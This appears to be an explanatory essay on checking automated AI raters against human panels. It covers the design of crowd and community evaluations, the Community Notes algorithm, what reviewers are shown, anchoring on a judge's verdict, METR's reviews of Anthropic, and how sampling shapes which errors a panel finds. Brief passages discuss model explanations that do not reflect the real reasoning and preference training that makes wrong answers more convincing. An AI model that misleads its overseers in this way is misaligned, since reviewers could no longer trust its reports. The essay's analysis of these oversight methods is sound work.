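*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covered more people and asked more about them. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowd workers, including samples of the British and American public. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 75 countries and 300 people in each of the two samples, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then wrote a prompt, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Participants wrote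 their own prompts, so differences between groups' ratings may come from what they asked as well as from how they judge.

Later work suggests that raters can disagree a great deal without dividing along the demographic lines that organisers use for quotas. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several sets of ratings. In the 2023 chatbot-safety data, agreement was low (an alpha of 0.24), but demographic traits predicted the ratings only weakly. On toxic comments, where agreement was about as low, demographic traits predicted the ratings much better, and age mattered most.

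*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a rater's past behaviour or moral values predict safety ratings better than demographic groups do. Because such individual data is hard to collect, the paper tests cultural values as a simpler guide. It reports that culture matters even in PRISM and in DIVE, a set of safety ratings of AI-generated images, and describes neither dataset as designed to bring out cultural disagreement. That description is fair for DIVE but less so for PRISM, which deliberately sought out value-laden and culturally controversial topics.

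*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which presented DIVE, tested whether a language model could imitate reviewers from particular groups, which could help an organiser who can't find such reviewers. The model was told to rate images from the viewpoint of, say, an Asian woman of Generation X. Its ratings were compared with those of real people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.23, up from 0.024 when the model had no demographic information, but still far too low for the model to replace reviewers from those groups.

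### Samiksha, a community-built evaluation in India

Hamna and colleagues built Samiksha between June and August 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India worked on it with Karya, an organisation that offers paid data work to people with few opportunities, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance.

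They first interviewed five health organisations, most of which had already run chatbots. They drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older people, and added a catch-all category. Karya then recruited five native speakers of each language, who wrote 810 questions from scratch. One woman explained that she had given birth by caesarean six years earlier and that everybody was telling her it was time for another child. She hoped for a normal delivery and wanted to know the risks and precautions. Her medical question arose partly from family pressure, a context that a translated exam question would lack.

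The health organisations disagreed about what a good answer looks like. One favoured reassurance, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. These left out some of the most specific advice, such as asking for missing details and considering the user's family circumstances, partly because the test allowed the chatbot only one reply.

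Three models answered every question, and 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers. For each criterion they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a voice note explaining why. They also compared answers in pairs. Karya paid 20 rupees per evaluation task. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers using the same criteria.

The AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while the human reviewers spread their scores more widely. The two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human scores. All the judges ranked Llama 3.1 last. In the pairwise comparisons, however, the human reviewers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o's results favored Sarvam-M, so a developer relying on GPT-4o would have chosen a different model from the one the community preferred.

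Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace human evaluators in this setting, because people noticed missing information and small errors that the AI judges overlooked. The scores only partly support this. A wider spread of scores can come from finer judgment or from random error, and both random error and scores bunched at the top lower a correlation. The study deliberately had no reference answers, so a disagreement about accuracy, which the reviewers found hard to judge, doesn't show who was right. The evidence is stronger for clarity and for usefulness to someone in the community, because the reviewers' opinion of these qualities is close to what the test is trying to measure.

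The reviewers' backgrounds also limit the result. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had education beyond high school. They may not have the same trouble with a chatbot's language as an older villager with little schooling.

*UPDESH* (2025) extended the method of collecting questions to healthcare, education, finance and law, and obtained 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages.

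### Community Notes

Community Notes works on a much larger scale. A contributor who thinks a post on X is misleading writes a short note with sources, and other contributors rate the note. Notes that pass appear publicly under the post. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been allowed to write notes. An AI-written note labels a post as misleading and gives reasons, so it is in effect an automated rating. The contributors who rate the note are the panel that checks it.

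Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the scoring model when the system still had that name. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful":

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is this rater's leniency. The factors *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The term *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. A note appears publicly if *i<sub>n</sub>* is at least 0.40 and counts as not helpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes between those thresholds need more ratings.

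Nobody tells the algorithm what the raters' politics are. It estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the ratings. It also penalises large values of *i<sub>n</sub>* five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. Li and Bakker note that in practice *f<sub>u</sub>* corresponds closely to political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

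A small example shows why a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (*i<sub>u</sub>* = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Two notes each get 20 ratings. Leaving the penalties aside, the model fits them like this:

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Share helpful | *f<sub>n</sub>* | *i<sub>n</sub>* |
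|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains most of its support, so note A stays hidden, while note B appears. An earlier version of the system, which only required 84% helpful ratings, would have shown both.

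Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the change in a survey. People who saw notes chosen by the new type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The researchers also used this survey to pick the algorithm, and picking it that way tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes below the threshold for display.

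Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from the period up to mid-2024. Only 10% were displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as new ratings came in, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed. Notes on health and political posts were more likely to disappear. Once a note was visible, raters with views similar to the writer's became more supportive and raters with opposing views became more negative, so some notes lost the agreement that had put them on display.

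Notes also typically arrive after most of a post's readers have seen it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. The averages may differ because they cover different periods or measure the delay from different starting points.

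Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, the largest AI writer, which the company runs, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes rated helpful, and its notes received 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes. The news outlet Indicator objects that power over the notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose systems favour certain topics and languages.

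The company's AI writer reduces the number of ratings it needs by withdrawing notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The company also trained one of the writer's two language models on what volunteers had previously found helpful. This probably improves the notes, but it also makes approval weaker evidence of accuracy, because a system trained to please raters can learn to sound convincing as well as to be right. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed such a system, also raised the concern that polished AI writing could outweigh more substantive notes by people.

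Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. A smaller share of the AI notes were shown publicly (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), but the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

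Li and Bakker also say that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. But in their model, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among both neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, on a scale where "helpful" is 1. The figure for right-leaning raters matters most because the system is meant to find agreement between the sides.

None of these ratings measures accuracy directly. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that measured it and found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the study covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources and predates the AI writers.

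### When the minority is right

Averaging ratings can hide the judgments of the people who know most about a harm. If everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population finds an answer demeaning and nobody else does, a representative panel of any size will approve it by 95% to 5% in a majority vote.

The Community Notes model protects a large minority better, because a note can't pass if only one political side likes it. But this also lets a large group block a true note. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that the system can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

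A small group gets much less protection. The published model places each rater on a single line, which mostly captures left and right. Suppose a note insults a group that makes up 5% of the raters on each side of that line, and everyone else rates it helpful. With μ at 0.4, as in the example above, the note's *i<sub>n</sub>* is 0.55 and it appears. The 2022 version also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This was meant to exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude someone who regularly saw a problem that others missed.

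Wojcik and colleagues set a high bar for displaying a note because they considered a bad note shown to everyone more damaging than a good one held back. In their survey, the notes the method selected beat the alternatives in perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. These are good reasons to use the method to decide what to display to a whole country, but they don't help someone find out whether an automated judge fails a small group.

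A panel's organisers can keep each group's ratings separate. The DICES dataset stores the distribution of votes across demographic groups, so a user can see that one group objected even if the overall result looks fine. Someone still has to decide whether the objection should change the rating.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have a developer decide explicitly how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. Their method starts from a dataset of examples labelled by people from different groups. For each new item, the system repeatedly draws jurors from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts how each would rate the item, and averages each jury's predictions. The final rating is the median of these averages.

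Suppose members of a targeted group would rate a comment 0.8 for harassment and everyone else would rate it 0.2. A jury that gives the group 5% of the seats produces an average of 0.23, while one that gives it half the seats produces 0.50. If the platform removes comments above 0.4, it would remove this one only under the second jury. The method doesn't determine which jury is right, but the developer has to choose one openly. With an ordinary average, the group's share depends on who happened to do the labelling.

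Jury learning also predicts the ratings of individuals, not just demographic types, which fits the evidence that a rater's own behaviour is a better guide than their demographics. But its jurors are only predictions based on people in a dataset. If the dataset contains only three people from a group, every jury draws on the same three, however many seats the group has. Predicted jurors can also only rate the answers they are given, whereas the health organisations in India could tell the researchers that a good answer should begin with a question.

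## What reviewers are shown

Human reviewers, like predicted jurors, can judge only what they are shown. In the example of the 100,000 chatbot answers, the company decides whether its panel sees only the judge's verdicts, the answers as well, or everything the judge had. Each addition lets the panel catch some errors but not others.

### Six levels of access

Suppose the chatbot answers questions about public benefits, and a user asks about a heating grant. The chatbot correctly explains who qualifies but gives the application deadline as 30 April instead of 31 March. The judge passes the answer.

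At the lowest level, reviewers see only the score, "pass" or "fail". They can spot a breakdown that distorts the totals, such as a day on which the judge passed everything after months of passing 95%. If the true pass rate were still 95%, 200 passes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 28,500 tries. But reviewers can't tell whether any particular verdict, including the one on the heating grant, is wrong.

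The second level adds the rated output, here the user's question and the chatbot's answer. Reviewers can now catch an answer that breaks off halfway or contradicts itself. They still can't spot the wrong date, because it reads as smoothly as the right one would. Samiksha's reviewers in India worked at this level, without reference answers, and found accuracy hard to judge.

Reviewers who have the source material, in this case the official page about the grant, can see that the date is wrong. (The physicians who marked MedQADE had the flashcard's answer for the same purpose.) But the reviewers still can't tell whether the judge broke a rule in the rubric or followed one that ignores dates.

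The fourth level adds the rubric and the judge's instructions. Suppose the instructions tell the judge to compare the eligibility conditions with the official page but don't mention deadlines. If the judge passes a wrong deadline, it has followed its instructions, and it will keep passing wrong deadlines for every grant until the company changes those instructions. Reviewers at this level still can't see when the judge reached a correct verdict for a bad reason.

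The judge's explanation can show that it reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose an answer leaves out the deadline, and the judge fails it but explains that the income limit it gives is out of date. The limit is in fact current. The panel also fails the answer, because of the missing deadline, so the verdicts match, but the judge will probably fail good answers that state the same limit. An explanation can also leave out something that influenced the verdict. For example, a judge that favours long answers may give only reasons about content. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' stated reasoning did not always reflect how they reached their answers.

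At the highest level of access, reviewers have the full record of all 100,000 ratings, choose their own cases and can rerun the judge. They can test whether the judge rates longer answers more highly by adding harmless sentences to short answers that it failed and rerunning it on them. If many now pass, length is affecting the verdicts.

Even this doesn't reveal an error in the source material. In a Hindustan Times article, Tallam mentions a Hindi reply with perfect grammar that cites a procedure replaced three months ago. If the official page is equally out of date, the chatbot will give the wrong procedure, the judge and the reviewers will accept it, and an applicant will probably be the first to notice.

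### Seeing the judge's verdict first

Reviewers should not receive the automated judge's score and explanation at the same time as the source material and rubric they use to reach a verdict. The score and explanation suggest a verdict, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions with too little scrutiny.

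Anchoring can make a bad judge look good. In the example, reviewers who worked blind disagreed with the judge on 32 of the 400 answers, 16 that it had passed and 16 that it had failed. If they had seen its verdicts first and accepted its verdict on half of each group, they would have recorded only 16 disagreements.

| | Blind review | Judge's verdict shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92% | 96% |
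| Measured sensitivity | 96% | 98% |
| Measured specificity | 20% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The judge is identical in both columns. The panel also finds 20 unacceptable answers in each, so its overall pass rate would not show that anything had changed.

Tallam's article describes a controlled study of this effect, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), presented at an Association for Computational Linguistics venue. In the study, 410 crowd workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose which themes applied to each, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. The task is subjective, so more than one set of labels can be reasonable.

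The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York. One group of workers saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted. Five workers in each group labelled every excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with the Boston conversations, which brought the total to over 7,000 annotations.

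GPT-4's suggestions didn't save workers time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Workers without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw them. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the difference.

Workers who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, with small to medium effects. They didn't do detectably better or worse on the check questions, but these tested only basic understanding. Overall, workers failed the check questions 11.6% of the time.

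The suggestions also moved the workers' labels strongly towards the AI's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to score the models, measured performance rose significantly. A developer who built a test set this way would be giving the model credit for matching labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The New York list had 20 themes, and a suggestion may have reminded a worker of one they had missed. But even a helpful suggestion makes the label unsuitable for testing the system that suggested it. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI probably protects little against this influence, since workers rated the suggestions about as helpful with the disclosure as without it. Experts with an official source in front of them might resist a wrong suggestion better than crowd workers on a subjective task.

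### Keeping the two ratings independent

The company can avoid this problem by setting the order of work. First, the reviewers receive the answers, the source material and the rubric. Each records a verdict and a short reason, and the software locks both. The company can withhold the judge's instructions until then, because they often contain worked examples that hint at the verdict.

Second, the judge rates the same 400 answers without access to the human verdicts. If the company has already adjusted the judge's instructions until they worked well on these answers, the human verdicts have in effect leaked into the judge. The company should therefore run the check on answers it did not use for those adjustments.

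Third, someone compares the two sets of verdicts and calculates agreement, sensitivity and specificity. An adjudicator takes up the 32 disagreements only after this is done. The adjudicator should see both verdicts and both reasons in random order, without being told which came from the machine. The writing style may reveal which is which, so it's safer if the adjudicator records a first opinion before reading them.

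Adjudicating only disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the adjudicator agrees with the judge on 10 of the 32 disagreements, agreement rises from 368 answers to 378, or 94.5%. The company should therefore also report the rate from before adjudication.

Reviewers can then read the judge's explanations and revise their verdicts. If the software keeps both the original and revised verdicts, the company can count how often explanations led reviewers to correct a wrong verdict and how often they led reviewers to abandon a correct one.

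Published studies often omit the details readers need to check the human review process. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-generated texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements.

### When an explanation helps

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. In their study, published in April 2026, 19 undergraduates judged a language model's answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each student saw only the final answer for eight problems, and the final answer with the model's worked solution for eight others.

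The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the solution. Each condition had 152 verdicts, so the difference is only four verdicts and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the solutions helped.

Three language models rated the same answers, and for them the explanations made a large difference:

| Raters | Accuracy, answer alone | Accuracy, answer and explanation |
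|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, brief reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The models that had to answer immediately gained the most from seeing the solution, because without it they could barely do better than guessing. The students, who had passed a maths test to take part, could already check many of the answers themselves. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations are most useful when they give raters information they lack.

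To compare explanations from different models, the study uses a score that counts four groups of answers equally:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

Each *v* is the share of answers in a group that raters judge correctly with the explanation. The four groups are wrong answers that raters accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that they rejected (FN) or accepted (TP), when they saw the answer alone. A rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5. The model's own accuracy therefore can't inflate the score.

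Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. One stage of training steered Tulu 3.1, a small model, towards answers people prefer. Raters who read its explanations caught 71.7% of the grade-school maths errors in the FP group before that stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made explanations of wrong answers more convincing. The raters in these comparisons were language models, whose verdicts matched the students' only moderately (kappa of about 0.5), so the evidence about human reviewers is indirect.

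Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not consistently help. Marking the claims that a stronger model had flagged in a fact-check raised the score on factual questions by 0.026 to 0.086.

These explanations came from the model that answered the question rather than from a separate judge, but reviewers reading a judge's reasons face much the same problem. They can confirm "The answer gives 30 April, but the grant page gives 31 March" in seconds, whereas a reason like "The answer is accurate and complete" may reassure them without giving them anything to check. An explanation is most likely to help when it points to evidence that reviewers can inspect and may have missed, and when they read it after recording their own verdict.

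### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

When outsiders check a company's claims, the company controls how much they see, and readers of the review usually see even less. METR's reviews of Anthropic in May and November 2026 had very different results for readers. The reviews covered what Anthropic's models can do and how fast they are improving, but the levels of access are much the same for a panel checking ratings.

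The May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the public report, none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

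METR also saw the survey questions. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so the answers couldn't establish that the chance was very low.

Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed employees to change their answers, but it couldn't check this directly because it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

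METR agreed that the risk was very low, but probably would not have if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use had produced no credible sign that the model could automate research in a dangerous field.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from this review and to veto its publication, but did neither, so METR could explain its criticisms in enough detail for readers to follow them. Readers still couldn't inspect the other non-public material, including internal monitoring of the pace of research, an internal review of the risk report, and a version of a report with five passages missing from the public version. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out of the risk report.

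METR had much deeper access for the November review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and records of code output and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

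METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Along with most of the key evidence, Anthropic redacted the detailed description of what METR had seen. The public version left readers with different amounts of evidence for each main conclusion:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | An estimate from benchmark scores of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but not the unreleased models behind part of it |
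| The use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the acceleration | Summaries of surveys and interviews, but not most of the internal evidence |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further progress in the next 12 months | The conclusion and METR's caveats, but not its analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The first conclusion is the easiest to examine, but even it depends partly on unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic document estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified these models only by codenames. Readers can't test them and have only the score for this part of the evidence.

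The last conclusion requires the most trust. METR wasn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reader who sees only the final view can't tell whether METR resolved its earlier doubts or ran out of time.

Anthropic made the redactions partly out of concern about helping other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive. He also argued that faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that worried METR, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

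The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, because if faster AI research is dangerous, instructions for speeding it up are too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial advantage.

METR used its access to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers can't verify this themselves, but they know that a reviewer with more evidence disagreed with the published account.

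A reviewer can also tell readers how much its conclusions depend on information withheld from them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November, METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal.

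### Privacy and trade secrets

Some limits on access protect people other than the developer. Users of the benefits chatbot may mention their income, an illness or their immigration status, and may not expect a panel to read what they wrote. Reviewers can usually check a rating without names and addresses, but removing other details can make that impossible. Suppose the heating grant has an income limit of £14,500 and the user earns £14,200. If the company replaces that figure with "£14,000 to £15,000", reviewers can't tell whether the chatbot was right to say that the user qualifies.

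In such cases, the company could ask users for permission, or let a few reviewers read the originals on a secure system that prevents copying. Those reviewers could check the rating, but everyone else would have to trust them, as METR's readers did.

Trade secrecy can also have a legitimate purpose. Competitors could copy a judge's instructions, and people who know exactly what a judge rewards can aim at that instead of doing better work. A pupil who learned that an essay-scoring program favours long paragraphs could write longer paragraphs without writing better ones. But secrecy would hide faults in the instructions, such as a failure to account for deadlines. Showing reviewers the instructions under a confidentiality agreement avoids most of this conflict, as long as they may report the faults they find.

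That last condition has been hard to negotiate with AI developers. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries October 2026 reporting from Reuters, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

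One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but staff would probably speak less freely to the evaluators with a colleague in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

CNA also describes a separate arrangement with METR, whose terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

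Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

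## Which cases reach the panel, and what a sample can show

In the running example, the panel reads 400 out of 100,000 answers. How the company picks those answers affects which of the judge's errors the panel can find. The fewer it picks, the more common an error must be for the panel to be likely to see it.

### The chance of meeting an error

Suppose a certain kind of error affects a share *p* of the judge's ratings. A random rating is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random ratings are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that the sample contains at least one such error is therefore

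$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose that once in 1,000 ratings, the judge passes an answer that tells people to cancel a benefit they are entitled to. About 100 of the 100,000 answers would then have this problem. A random sample of 400 has a 33% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup>) of including at least one of them, so about two times in three the panel would see no example of the problem.

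| Answers in the sample | Error occurs once in 100 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The total number of ratings hardly matters. A random sample of 400 from ten million answers would have the same 33% chance. A company that says it reviews "1% of cases" therefore tells us little, because 1% of 5,000 cases is 50 and 1% of a million is 10,000.

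### What a clean sample rules out

If the panel finds no error of some kind, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common that error can be. The usual standard is 95% confidence, so we look for the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

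$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 400 answers, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%. A clean sample rules out higher rates, but up to 750 of the 100,000 answers could still contain the error. The wrong advice to cancel a benefit appears in one in 1,000 answers, which is well below the limit. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the panel would have to read 3,000 answers without finding an error. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 answers.

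The panel in the example disagreed with the judge on 32 answers, so its sample was not clean overall, but the rule applies separately to each kind of error that the reviewers would have recognised and did not find. If they find one case instead of none, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.2%. If they miss half of the errors in the sample, the limit after a clean sample doubles to 1.5%.

### When a systematic error looks like an accident

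Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers, or 2,000, are in a regional dialect, and the judge rates 20% of them incorrectly. That makes 400 wrong ratings, all with the same cause.

A random sample of 400 contains, on average, 8 dialect answers and 1.6 of these errors. The chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)<sup>400</sup>, or 80%. If reviewers miss half of the errors, the chance that they find at least one falls to 55%.

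Seeing one dialect error is also not enough to reveal the pattern. The sample has exactly one 32% of the time and exactly two 26% of the time, mixed in with about 30 other disagreements. Even sorting the answers by dialect would give a reviewer little evidence. The judge is wrong on about 8% of all answers, and at that rate a group of eight would contain two or more errors 13% of the time by chance. A reviewer who found two dialect errors in eight answers could easily attribute them to chance, even though they have a common cause.

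If the company draws 100 answers in the dialect instead, the panel can expect about 20 errors, compared with about 8 if the judge's error rate were the same there as elsewhere. At that lower rate, 20 or more errors would occur in only about one in 8,600 such samples. So 100 answers in the dialect can reveal a higher error rate that 400 from the whole pool would probably leave unclear.

This works only if someone thought to define the group. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru that found different error rates across demographic groups. Earlier evaluations had missed these gaps because they ignored who the systems were classifying. Abeliuk and colleagues, who study how chatbots treat different users, distinguish three kinds of signal in what a user writes: names and similar surface markers, writing style and dialect,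 and explicit statements of identity. A company could start with this list when deciding which groups to sample.

The panel then has to find the group's cases. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research in which models struggled to infer people's demographic traits from realistic conversations, so software that sorts answers by group will make mistakes. Some mistakes are tolerable. If 40 of the 100 supposed dialect answers are really in the standard language, the panel can still expect to find about 15 errors, nearly twice the ordinary number. It is worse if the software recognises only the mildest forms of the dialect and the judge fails mainly on the strongest.

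Abeliuk and colleagues also propose keeping a request's meaning constant while changing the user's style. A company could adapt this by having a fluent speaker rewrite 100 standard-language answers in the dialect without changing their meaning, then running the judge on both versions. Any consistent gap between the verdicts would come from the dialect or the rewriting.

The panel can't do this for every group, because 30 groups of 100 answers each would take 3,000 readings. If the company flags any group whose error rate would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it should expect one or two false alarms among 30 groups that have no problem. It can check the flagged groups by drawing a fresh sample from each.

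### Ways of choosing the cases

Random selection gives every answer the same chance of review. In stratified selection, the company divides the answers into groups and draws a set number from each. Risk-based selection favours cases where an error seems likely or would do serious harm, such as answers that mention a deadline or a sum of money. Disagreement-based selection picks answers that two judges rated differently. In an appeal, an affected person brings the case.

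| Selection | Errors it tends to find | Errors it tends to miss | Does it give the overall error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Common errors of any kind | Rare errors and errors in small groups | Yes |
| Stratified | Errors in groups someone defined | Errors in groups nobody defined | Yes, after weighting |
| Risk-based | Errors where organisers expect them | Errors in cases that looked safe | Only if every case has a known chance of selection |
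| Disagreement-based | Errors that only one judge makes | Errors both judges make | Only with a random share of agreed cases |
| Appeals | Errors that hurt someone who can see them | Errors in someone's favour or out of sight | No |

A stratified sample can serve two purposes, and they pull in different directions. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the company can use Neyman allocation, which gives each group a share of the sample in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. For yes-or-no errors, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.4 for the dialect and about 0.27 for the rest, so the dialect should get

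$$400 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.4}{0.02 \times 0.4 + 0.98 \times 0.27} \approx 12$$

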